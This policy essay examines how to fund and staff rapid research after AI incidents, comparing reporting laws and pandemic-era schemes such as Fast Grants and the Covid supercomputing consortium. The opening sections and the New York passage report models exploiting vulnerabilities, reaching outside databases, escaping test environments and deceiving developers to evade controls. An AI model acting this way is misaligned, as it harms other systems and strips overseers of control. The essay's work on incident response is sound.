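# Rapid-response research for AI incidents and sudden jumps in AI capability

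## What a rapid research response has to mobilise

Rapid-response research aims to establish, within days or a few weeks of an event, what happened, how serious it is and what to do about it. Public health and computer security have long had teams for this. The need is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where it arises from incidents and capability jumps. An AI incident occurs when an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits set for it. A capability jump occurs when a new model performs much better at some task than forecasts or earlier models suggested. Even a jump that harms no one can leave regulators and defenders with plans built for a weaker model.

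AI incidents were already happening by late 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's AI law, point to models that exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on other platforms. Singer and colleagues say policymakers face a dilemma, because acting too early may entrench a bad policy and waiting for evidence leaves people exposed. Faster research gives policymakers that evidence sooner.

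Ordinary research is too slow for that. A grant usually takes months from application to payment, journal review takes months more, and government hiring is no quicker. Models change on the same timescale. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, points out that OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low cyber and biological risk in August 2024 and rated a newer system medium within seven months. A study that goes through this process may well describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

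### Finding out and stopping

Research and containment are separate jobs. Containment means stopping the harm, for instance by closing an account, withdrawing a model or repairing software an attacker is exploiting. Research means finding out what happened and what it implies. Ortega's examples from older industries show that research can take much longer than containment. US authorities shut the country's airspace within an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center in 2001. Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the Three Mile Island meltdown of 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started a fire-safety research programme after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and the resulting rules came in 1980.

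Rapid-response research falls between those speeds. It has to be ready while officials are still deciding what to contain, and careful enough that the slower inquiry does not start from a wrong account.

The two jobs can also conflict. Switching a model off protects people but may leave investigators unable to reproduce what it did, while leaving it running for study prolongs the exposure. In the first hours, the sensible order is to save the logs, record the exact versions of the model and any tests involved, along with the full sequence of inputs and outputs, and then pause access to the model where possible. If the danger is immediate, containment cannot wait for complete records.

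### Analysts, money, computing power and access

A response needs analysts who can read a model's records, design tests and judge the results. It often also needs specialists in the affected field, because someone who understands language models may know nothing about water treatment or viruses. It needs money to pay these people before anyone knows whether the event was serious, which is difficult for funders who expect a research plan. It also needs computing power. A model can behave differently each time it runs, so a single demonstration is weak evidence, and investigators may have to repeat a long task many times under varied conditions.

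Investigators also need access to the model and its records. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them examine the model's internal parameters and activity. The records include safety documents, test results and transcripts of what a model wrote, reasoned and did during a task. Ortega suggests that investigators should have extensive black-box access, some white-box access and the relevant documents. Ortega notes that no existing tool can reliably explain why a model produced a given output, so white-box access mainly speeds up the black-box work.

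Too little access can stop a response that has everything else it needs. Analysts can come from another institution, a donor can supply money, and a university can lend computers, but nobody outside the developer can recreate a transcript that the developer has kept private or deleted. The developer can also alter or withdraw a model, so outsiders may end up testing a different version from the one that misbehaved.

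Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download, and some harms are visible in a system's public output. Even in these cases, the records of training and private use usually stay with the developer.

The organisations with access also tend to have the expertise. Singer and colleagues observe that frontier companies, which build the most advanced models, hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. In the first hours after an incident, the people best placed to explain it therefore work for the company with the most to lose from the explanation, and they are under commercial and political pressure to produce a coherent story quickly.

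### From event to advice

In an example from Ortega, a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-specialist intercept communications inside critical infrastructure. The developer then discovers that the model is coaching somebody through such an attack on an electricity substation.

A response can begin only once somebody notices the event. In this case the developer does, but news often comes from outside. Developers that sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to monitor police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other third parties to report. California's emergency-management office, Cal OES, runs a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially, according to its page *California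 Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Deciding whether an event matters is hard, especially for a near miss, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Nuclear operators work from detailed lists of events to report. In 2024 one of them notified the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission because a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no prospect of a meltdown. There is no such list for AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" harms such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Ortega objects that staff on duty at a developer may be unable to apply that test. If they learn that someone will use their model to amplify a flood of traffic against a water plant, and no water or cyber expert is on call, they can only guess whether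 serious harm is plausible.

Ortega proposes instead to do much of the deciding before release, when the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in the document counts as an incident, as the substation attack clearly does. Ortega concedes that a developer can reduce its reporting by claiming less. The suggested remedy is for a government agency to review the document and insist on broad claims. China, by contrast, has official guidelines that sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, as described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

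The response next needs a first finding, which is the earliest published result that others can check and act on, even if it is partial. A good first finding separates what investigators observed from what they infer, ranks the competing explanations and lists the evidence still missing. Investigators should also consider mundane explanations. A model that seems to have invented an attack may have repeated its training data or combined known techniques, and the attack might fail outside the environment where it appeared. Apparent evasion of monitoring could be the result of faulty logging.

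Checking means a different group repeats the test or reads the same transcripts. A root-cause investigation is slower and examines why the system behaved as it did, including how its developer trained it. The last step is a recommendation. Technical experts can say how reproducible a behaviour is and how far it might spread. Accountable officials should decide whether to halt access, warn rival developers or call a foreign government, because those decisions also depend on law, cost and civil liberties.

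A fair way to compare responses is to count the days from the event to the first finding and note what the finding could not establish. Counting days alone would favour haste, since a company can issue a confident statement on day one. A high count can also mean that nobody noticed the event for weeks, which is a different failure from slow analysis. For a capability jump, the count naturally starts on the day the developer announces or releases the model.

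### Deadlines for reporting

Governments have so far written more law about reporting incidents than about investigating them. The EU code is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues explain that developers of the most capable models may use it to show compliance with binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and that non-signatories must show equivalent compliance another way. The European Commission's enforcement powers over such models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

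In the United States, the rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York rewrote its RAISE Act through *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares with the other two.

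| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What starts the clock | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; one route to compliance with the AI Act | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights |
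| California, SB 53 | In force | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The developer determines, or has facts enough for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The developer has facts enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

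A reporting deadline does not create the capacity to investigate. New York's reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. None of these gives an investigator a transcript or a way to run the model. The state office must review the reports, but the reporting provisions do not require it to test anything.

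Signatories of the EU code must report much more, including the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, but the developer conducts the investigation itself. The first report does not have to include the root cause. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a full report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The reports are also hard for outsiders to use. California and New York both exempt them from public-records requests and plan only anonymised, aggregated annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A developer can meet every deadline in the table without producing a first finding that anyone else could check.

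Much that researchers would want to study falls outside the definitions. In New York, the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a model broke out of a test and into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the harm reached catastrophic scale or the model had deceived the developer to get around controls. The deception would count only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A jump in capability does not trigger a reporting deadline. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, so outsiders may first learn of the jump on release day.

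In November 2026, a California state report recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations are not yet law.

### Notice within 24 hours, and the first 72

Ortega proposes that developers alert a government agency as soon as they discover an incident, within 24 hours at the latest. Both sides would name contacts in advance, and the notice could go through a phone line or mailbox that the agency staffs around the clock. The notice would briefly describe the events leading up to the incident, its effects, and the developer's response so far. Ortega accepts that a developer may understand little after one day, but thinks the agency's need to start containment outweighs that.

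Short reporting deadlines have reasonable precedents. US laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an engineered organism escapes containment. Nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and airlines must report accidents immediately. In aviation and nuclear power, though, the reports go to agencies with their own investigators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at least two staff at every plant since the Three Mile Island accident.

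The better part of Ortega's proposal goes beyond the deadline. After containment, the agency could demand access to the model and the developer's documents, work out the root cause, and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness. The main gap is scope. The scheme covers only models already released to the public, and it leaves open whether and how it applies to open-weight models. Ortega says it could in principle extend to models in internal use, and that extension looks necessary after a year in which models escaped from test environments.

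Another argument is that responders in the first 72 hours lack a trusted link, agreed in advance, rather than expertise or notification. The link would connect the developer that holds the evidence, an outside evaluator that can test the developer's interpretation of it, and the officials with power to act. On the first day, the developer would preserve the evidence and write a preliminary account without certifying it as final. The evaluator, already cleared for secure access, would then challenge that account and could recommend safeguards before the analysis was complete.

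By the third day the incident is hard to keep quiet, because employees talk and users notice restrictions. The parties would therefore sort the information by who needs it. The public would hear whether access is on hold, who is reviewing the incident and when to expect the next update, while details that would let someone repeat an attack would go only to people working on the repair. These arrangements are hard to improvise, because a developer and an evaluator who start negotiating confidentiality terms on the day of the event can use up most of the 72 hours before anyone outside the developer has read a transcript.

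The argument seems right about access but seems to understate the difficulty of staffing. Much of the expertise exists, but many of the experts work for the developers, and a secure channel is of little use to an evaluator with nobody free to work on what comes through it. If the developer can suspend the arrangement when it is needed, outsiders will again have no access, which is a reason to put the right of access into law, as Ortega proposes.

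## Fast Grants: research money within 48 hours

Money is probably the easiest part of a rapid response to speed up, and a group of private donors tried to do so during the Covid-19 pandemic. Coronavirus researchers were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing federal grants on the new disease. In March 2020 Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, settled on the idea for Fast Grants in a five-minute call, as Stiffman recounts in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* (2023). They started the programme with Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley, and promised scientists a decision within 48 hours. The founders later wrote in the online magazine Future that they launched about ten days after having the idea. Applications opened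 on 7 April, according to the programme's page, *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*.

Those ten days depended on an existing organisation. Cowen chaired the university's Mercatus Center, a think tank that had run a quick-grant programme called Emergent Ventures since 2018. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* credits much of the speed to having that organisation in place and to Cowen being its boss. Mercatus charged less than 3% to run the scheme, partly because Emergent Ventures already had a system for making grants.

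The first donors included the Collison brothers, Elon Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Several people gave more than a million dollars each without speaking to the founders. Institutions mostly held back. The founders thought this was because the project looked "a bit weird" and individuals were more willing to take the risk.

### From application to payment

Applicants filled in a form that took less than half an hour and asked for between $10,000 and $500,000. Twenty reviewers, mostly early-career scientists from leading universities and laboratories, divided up the applications using custom software written by the team. At least three reviewers read every application that won money, but only one or two had to be enthusiastic about it. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically review a successful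 application in three phases, and a decision takes 200 to 600 days.

Fast Grants then paid as quickly as the recipient's university could accept the money. Scientists could spend it on anything that advanced their Covid-19 research. In return they sent a monthly update, which could be a single paragraph, and posted their papers publicly as soon as they submitted them to a journal.

The founders limited eligibility to academics who ran their own research group, were already working on a project that could help within six months, and needed more money to finish it. These limits probably saved more time than the short form did, because reviewers did not have to guess whether an applicant could find a laboratory or recruit a team, and recipients could spend the grant immediately on supplies and salaries. The limits also excluded companies, junior scientists without their own group, and anyone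 with a good idea who had not started work on it.

The founders had expected the rule to keep applications to a few hundred, but about 4,000 serious ones arrived in the first week. Within days, according to Inside Philanthropy, the team had committed about $21 million to 127 of them, an average of roughly $165,000 each, and it then stopped taking applications while it looked for more money.

Fast Grants says it made more than 130 awards with a 48-hour turnaround, but at least one early grant took longer. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) gives the dates for Jonathan Maguire, a Toronto paediatrician studying Covid-19 in families. Maguire applied on 6 April, a day before the official opening, was approved on 16 April and received the money on 20 April. Two weeks from application to payment is still very fast for medical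 research.

Fast Grants lengthened its promised turnaround to 14 days for the second call, which opened on 12 July. By then the obvious projects were under way, and reviewers often needed to look more closely at proposals and earlier results. Fast Grants could still approve urgent cases at once. It had made 176 awards by mid-August, and by January 2022 it had spent all its money, more than $50 million, on over 260 projects.

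### Did the money change anything?

In 2021 the founders surveyed only scientists who had received grants. In their answers, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. The founders did not publish how many scientists they asked or how many answered. Recipients also had a reason to answer favorably, since Fast Grants might fund them again.

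There was also no comparison group, although Fast Grants could have drawn one from the well over 5,000 applications it turned down, some of which must have come close. Counting how many of those near-winners completed their projects anyway would have given a much better idea of what the money changed. The founders concede that most recipients might have eventually found the money elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the 64%. They make the more modest estimate that Fast Grants did not affect the vaccine timeline but brought some important work forward by perhaps six months.

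Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told Stiffman that efforts to improve science funding have generally been made with good intentions "but without good evidence" that they worked. But Nosek applauds donors for experimenting, and his center received a Fast Grant.

Individual cases are more persuasive than the survey. John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa, told Borthwick that existing cancer grants did not allow work on a Covid-19 vaccine. A Fast Grant paid for the first data, which helped win a major grant from Canada's public health-research funder. Quick grants can support a project in this way until slower funding arrives. Several applicants told Cowen's team in April 2020 that they expected other funding to take six months, or four if they were lucky.

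The founders' favourite example is SalivaDirect, a Covid-19 test from Yale University. Early in the pandemic, the standard test required a trained person to take a swab from deep inside the nose, and swabs and trained staff were both scarce. The Yale team showed that saliva could work just as well. According to the founders, the team could not get timely funding from its own School of Public Health, although Yale had an endowment of more than $30 billion. SalivaDirect received emergency approval from the US drug regulator in August 2020, about four months after Fast Grants opened. The founders picked this success from more than 260 projects, and they say many of the others led to nothing useful.

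Some projects stalled for reasons that money could not fix. Fast Grants paid for US trials of existing drugs, but very few of the trials took place, usually because university ethics boards and other internal offices were slow to approve them.

### Hasty review and familiar names

InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles donors and advocacy groups, reports two criticisms of Fast Grants from an October 2020 Washington Post article. Several scientists, including infectious-disease specialists, doubted that such hasty review could produce well-designed studies. The other criticism was that the young reviewers favoured applicants with prominent backgrounds and affiliations.

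According to the founders' figures, each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours over the life of the programme, which received more than 6,000 applications. That works out to only four to eight minutes of reviewers' time per application. Most rejected proposals probably got less, since at least three people read each funded one.

IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), an essay from a Washington think tank, defends this by arguing that a few big successes decide how well a funder does in a crisis, so screening out weak projects matters less than funding more projects sooner. That seems right for something like a diagnostic test, which a regulator will check before anyone relies on it. It is less convincing for a study that officials will act on the same week, because a bad one can do damage before anybody corrects it. The founders do not always recommend a 48-hour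 turnaround, and their move to 14 days suggests that they saw the problem.

The founders reply to the charge of favouritism that their scoring ignored an applicant's institution. They had expected scientists at the top universities to have plenty of money already and were surprised when a large share of the grants went to the top twenty, often to people with little or no other Covid-19 funding. This shows that the winners needed the money, but not that equally needy scientists at less famous universities had the same chance. Reviewers from leading institutions with a few minutes for each form may well favour familiar names, despite the scoring rules.

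### Governments that tried to be quick

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) was making fast grants long before Cowen and Collison. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023) dates the practice to 1990, and the present scheme, RAPID, took its name in 2009. The NSF used fast grants after Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. According to *Process review of UKRI's research and innovation response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Arnold and colleagues, 2021), a scientist applying to RAPID sends a proposal of two to five pages explaining why the research is urgent, NSF staff usually decide without outside reviewers, and the award is at most $200,000 for up to a year.

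IFP reports that the NSF's RAPID scheme and a related one usually deliver money in less than a month, while a typical federal science grant takes 9 to 12 months to review. In 2020 the NSF made more than 800 pandemic-related grants worth $140 million, nearly all of them through these two schemes. The grants attracted far less attention than Fast Grants, though they were worth well over twice what Fast Grants spent in total.

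The NIH spent about ten times as much as the NSF on the pandemic that year but moved more slowly. For 266 of its Covid-19 grants, the median gap between the funding announcement and the award was 137 days. This is partly because Congress requires the NIH to use outside review for most grants but lets the NSF skip it for certain ones. More generally, the economist John Cochrane (2021) argues that whoever hands out taxpayers' money has to worry about fraud, favouritism and waste, and that officials get little reward for speed. An agency answerable to a legislature cannot dismiss a bad grant as easily as a private donor can. Still, RAPID suggests that public agencies can sometimes overcome this obstacle. The NSF's own inspector general found its pandemic spending prudent, partly because the agency had used a scheme whose controls were already in place.

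The United Kingdom's experience is more instructive because Kolarz and colleagues measured how long scientists waited. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, initially aimed to decide on applications within two weeks but soon extended the target to six. Based on the dates award holders reported for applying and hearing back, at most about 40% of them had an answer within six weeks.

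| Scheme | Who judged the applications | Target | Reported time to a decision or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, April 2020 | 20 scientists | 48 hours | Over 130 grants "on this clock"; at least one took 10 days to approve and 14 to pay |
| NSF RAPID | NSF staff | None stated | Payment usually in under a month |
| NIH scheme for makers of Covid-19 tests (RADx-Tech) | Outside panels, largely from industry | None stated | 35 days on average to funding, for successful applicants |
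| UKRI's Covid-19 calls | Outside reviewers and panels | 2 weeks, then 6 | At most about 40% decided within 6 weeks; over a third took more than 10 |

UKRI had sped up its usual process without simplifying it. It received more than 6,300 applications, over a third of a normal year's load, and had to process many of them within two or three months. Staff sometimes had to approach 20 or 30 people to get three reviews, because experts were overworked or were applying for the same money. Many staff described burnout.

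UKRI also ran short of money. On 23 July 2020 its leadership approved a request to move £177 million of its own budget into Covid-19 research. The Treasury approved £120 million 67 days later, and over 100 projects that had passed review had to wait in the meantime. Even with fast reviewers, a funder can't promise a decision within two weeks if it needs permission to spend the money.

One part of the UK effort did better. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* (Chinnery, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes it from inside the Medical Research Council, which had developed an emergency procedure during the Ebola and Zika outbreaks. The council helped open a first call for applications on 4 February 2020, nine weeks before Fast Grants, and the reviewing panel met 18 days after that call closed. A later call took applications continuously, with weekly panels and a target of ten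 days. None of the later call's award holders in the UKRI survey had waited more than ten weeks.

### Wasted trials and the RECOVERY exception

Fast funding also attracts weak proposals. Chinnery and colleagues suspect that their shortened form encouraged poorer applications, and they noticed scientists trying to "shoe-horn" existing projects into the emergency calls. They funded only about a tenth of applications to the rolling call, even though they had money to spare. Germany's main research funder also found proposals poorer than usual, according to Kolarz and colleagues, and a Dutch health funder saw several hurriedly planned projects change course after starting.

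The waste was worst in clinical trials. Route Fifty (2020) published an assessment that clinicians had spent millions of dollars on trials "so sloppy as to be pointless", and that flawed research had influenced misguided policies. Many trials were too small. A hospital that tests a drug on a few dozen patients will rarely learn whether it saves lives, and fifty hospitals doing so separately, each with its own rules for dosing and measurement, may not learn much more. Fast Grants made an award to Elizabeth Ogburn of Johns Hopkins University for a platform to help such teams combine their protocols and data. Its list of awards describes most Covid-19 trials outside a few centrally organised ones as "small and/or redundant".

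RECOVERY, one of the centrally organised trials, was run from Oxford and randomly assigned Covid patients in hospitals across the UK to several existing drugs or to ordinary care. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and by June it had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

The trial's start-up money also came quickly. *Rapid research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how the Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, a partnership between the university and the local hospitals, redirected its own research funds to get the trial going. The larger advantage was that the National Health Service has research staff in its hospitals. *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK* recounts that on 16 March 2020 the health department told publicly funded research staff to put nationally sponsored Covid-19 studies first.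 The department later clarified that the national research network was pausing the set-up of other studies at NHS sites.

RECOVERY had patients, nurses, a common protocol and an instruction from senior leadership that set competing work aside. No donor could have bought those things in April 2020. In contrast, the Fast Grants founders say that by mid-2021 US researchers had completed trials of only ten drugs designed to treat Covid-19.

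The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale elsewhere in the UK. Chinnery and colleagues report that a virus research centre in Glasgow, which already had long-term public funding, sequenced and analysed the virus from Scotland's first confirmed case within 48 hours. The centre did not have to apply for funding before starting this work.

### Paying for research after an AI incident

An AI incident leaves less time to respond than the pandemic did. Fast Grants is considered quick, but it took ten days to set up and backed projects that could help within six months. When the first 72 hours matter, a fund that starts raising money after the incident will be too late. The donations, the reviewers and the legal means to pay people have to be in place beforehand, much as Mercatus already was for Cowen.

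Existing AI safety funders have aimed at similar speeds, with mixed results. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants offered $5 million to projects meant to benefit humanity's long-term future, and its application form took one or two hours to complete. *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* promised an answer within 14 days to applicants who chose a fast track and within 30 to 60 days to everyone else. For the fast track, Lightspeed borrowed the idea of "speculation grantors" from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where these individuals can approve grants without waiting for a full funding round. One applicant got an answer within a week but was still waiting for the money two months later.

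SFF's ordinary decisions have been slower. Manifund, a platform through which donors fund projects, many of them in AI safety, has applied to SFF for its own funding. One decision took about five months, compared with two or three months in earlier years.

These times come from ordinary rounds, in Lightspeed's case three years ago, so they do not show how quickly SFF, Manifund or the Long-Term Future Fund, another backer of AI safety work, could act in an emergency in 2026. It would help to ask each funder for the dates of application, decision and payment for its most urgent recent grants. The payment date matters because a small research group that cannot pay for computing time until the money arrives gains little from a decision within a week.

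The eligibility rule carries over well to AI incidents. A funder could limit applications to teams that already test AI models and have working software for doing so. That would leave perhaps a few dozen applicants, and reviewers could vet most of them in advance. The money would pay for staff time and computing power, though some of the computing power could be donated. Amazon's cloud division gave Fast Grants computing credits, a consortium lent supercomputers to Covid-19 researchers, and Anthropic has given credits to people defending software against attack.

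A grant cannot make an AI developer share the transcripts it holds, so the developer can hold up research much as ethics boards held up Fast Grants' drug trials. Quick grants could therefore do the most good for research that outsiders can do without permission, such as studies of open-weight models or of harms visible in public output.

A fund should also avoid paying ten teams to run ten small, incompatible tests. Models behave differently from one run to the next, so investigators could learn little from a few runs per team, just as doctors learned little from a few patients per hospital. A better arrangement, based on the RECOVERY trial, would have one group write the test protocol and the others add runs to a shared set of results. Some money should go to a team that tries to prove the first finding wrong, because a mistake in the protocol would affect every team using it.

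Many of the likeliest donors to AI incident research have a stake in its results. Few of the technology billionaires who paid for virus research did, so hardly anyone minded their involvement. Musk, a Fast Grants donor, has since founded the AI developer xAI. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder behind SFF, was an early investor in Anthropic. An evaluator investigating a developer could face awkward questions about whether the donor funding the work owns shares in that company or a rival. A fund can reduce the problem by pooling donations before any incident, publishing its donors' holdings and leaving the choice of grants to reviewers who have no such interests. Those terms would be much harder to negotiate in the two days after an incident, with the donors' own companies in the news.

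## The Covid-19 supercomputing consortium: computing time within days

Computing power was about as quick to arrange as money. In early March 2020 several American laboratories and technology companies were offering Covid-19 researchers time on their computers, each through its own scheme. On 11 March staff at IBM and other supercomputing specialists began exploring how to combine these efforts. The White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium on 22 March, and the first project started four days later.

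*The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), written by the consortium's organisers, is the fullest account. IBM spent the weekend of 14 and 15 March talking to the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which ran the world's two most powerful supercomputers. On 17 March Dario Gil, the head of IBM Research, took the plan to Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, who assigned a White House official to help set it up. By the end of that week NASA, the NSF, two universities and several cloud-computing companies had joined.

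Each member accepted a short statement of intent to provide computers and expertise free of charge, at its own risk and without liability to the others. The members signed no formal agreements with one another.

The consortium opened with 16 systems and more than 330 petaflops, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DOE provides more detail on COVID-19 supercomputing consortium* (2020). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. The supercomputing consortium's website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, gives final totals of 42 members and 603 petaflops.

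These totals are a poor guide to how much computing time the owners gave, since a member could list a large machine and lend only part of the time on it. NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre in California, initially set aside 1.25 million node-hours on its Cori machine (a node is one of the many linked computers inside a supercomputer). The consortium had no shared accounting system, so the organisers lacked usage figures for the whole scheme.

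### From a two-page request to a running project

Applicants described their work in no more than two pages, according to MICDE's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, a University of Michigan guide. They had to explain how the project would help against Covid-19, why it needed a supercomputer and how much computing time it would take. They also had to show that the method was feasible and that the team had used such machines before.

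A panel of scientists met every day at 11 a.m. to judge the proposals. By that afternoon, a second committee of members from the organisations lending the machines had matched the approved projects to suitable computers, and work could begin as early as the next morning. That timetable comes from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, one of the lenders. NERSC allowed one to two days for the same steps.

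Successful applicants then needed an account at the centre that owned the machine. The organisers expected this step to be slow because it was the only one that required a signed agreement, but the centres prioritised these requests and it typically took a day or two.

The consortium could review proposals daily because it received so few. Fifty arrived between 24 March and 15 April, a little over two a day, and the total reached 100 by 9 May. Over about two years, the consortium reviewed just over 200 proposals and supported about 115 projects. Fast Grants attracted far more applicants because almost any biologist can use a grant, including the many who don't know how to use a supercomputer.

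### Machines and staff already in place

The consortium could start so fast because most of what it needed was already in place. The computers had power, operators and working software. On 19 March the organisers asked XSEDE, an NSF-funded project that allocated time on research supercomputers, to handle the applications. XSEDE's online system already processed nearly 2,000 requests a year, and its team had a Covid-19 version ready three days later.

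The members also lent people. NERSC offered individual help from its staff and a faster queue for Covid-19 work. Nvidia provided a task force to make researchers' programs run better on the machines, and MathWorks, which makes the MATLAB software many scientists use, helped them adapt their MATLAB programs to large computers. This help probably mattered as much as the processors, since a team that has never used a particular supercomputer can easily lose its first week to software problems.

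Some of the projects had practical uses. A Duke University team simulated airflow through a ventilator to work out how patients with different lungs could share one, and used the results to apply for emergency approval from the US drug regulator. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used the supercomputers to predict which compounds might work against the virus. Laboratory tests then identified three existing drugs that inhibited the virus, and two of these went into clinical trials.

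The organisers picked these examples, but they are also candid about the consortium's limits. Brase and colleagues count more than 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of 2021, yet call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects in basic biology and early drug research did well. Projects on patient care, which could have helped soonest, did less well, partly because the teams had less experience with supercomputers. These teams also struggled to get patient data and had few links to doctors and emergency officials. The organisers think that involving the national health and emergency agencies earlier would have helped.

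It is also unclear how much of this work depended on the consortium. PSC was also giving Covid-19 researchers computing time through its ordinary channels, and it could allocate some time on its main machine at its own discretion. But the consortium made it much easier for researchers without contacts at a supercomputing centre to find a machine.

### The cost of improvising

In 2021 the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, proposed a permanent successor to the consortium. Two of the consortium's organisers helped write the proposal. *National Strategic Computing Reserve* also describes the drawbacks of the original. Running the consortium added heavily to the workload of the people involved, and other scientists' projects had to wait because computing time went to the consortium. Both drawbacks are tolerable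 for a few months but hard to justify for years. The consortium stopped taking requests on 1 May 2022.

The consortium saved time in March 2020 by doing without formal agreements, but this caused problems later. Because it had no rules on who would own the results, it could support only open research that the teams would publish, which excluded much of the private work on treatments. The council adds that a scheme limited to basic research would be inadequate for cybersecurity or for protecting critical infrastructure. Supporting only publishable research would also be awkward after an AI incident, when the most useful result may be a working method of attack that nobody should publish.

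### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

The proposed reserve is modelled on the US Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships and crews the military can call on in wartime. Owners of computers would agree in advance to hand over a large share of their machines and support staff in an emergency. A permanent office would write the rules for activating the reserve, keep the application system ready and hold at least one exercise a year. In the exercises, the staff who run the machines would get to know the epidemiologists, hurricane modellers and officials who might need them.

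The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software linking the machines another $2 million. Most of the expense would be spare capacity, because agencies would need about 20% more computing than they normally use. An agency that spends $500 million a year on computing would need roughly another $100 million. Agencies could use the extra machines for ordinary work between emergencies.

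The government set up a pilot office but apparently got no further than planning. In August 2024 the office helped arrange a discussion exercise for 20 experts, mostly from federal agencies. They worked through two scenarios, a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity". The participants had not settled whether it should do research or directly support emergency operations, and they identified a lack of legal authority as a major obstacle to agencies taking part.

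NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists no activity on the reserve after a workshop in March 2025, and the reserve seems to have stalled there. That is a pity, because the office and software would have cost only $4 million a year. Even without spare machines, they could have kept the agreements, contacts and application forms ready.

### Public computing for AI research

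The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the NSF, is the closest thing American AI researchers have to the consortium. It began as a pilot in 2024, giving researchers free access to computers, data and AI models from public agencies and companies. The NSF says it has supported more than 800 projects. Pandemic PACT, a database of research grants, lists a project to apply the consortium's lessons to NAIRR.

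So far those lessons have not produced an emergency route. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of request as of January 2026: research, teaching, small start-up projects and partnerships with particular companies. Start-up requests are the quickest, with a review within two weeks, and give a team up to three months on one system, mainly to learn how it works and test software. An outside evaluator could perhaps use one for a first look at an open-weight model, but two weeks is too slow for the first 72 hours.

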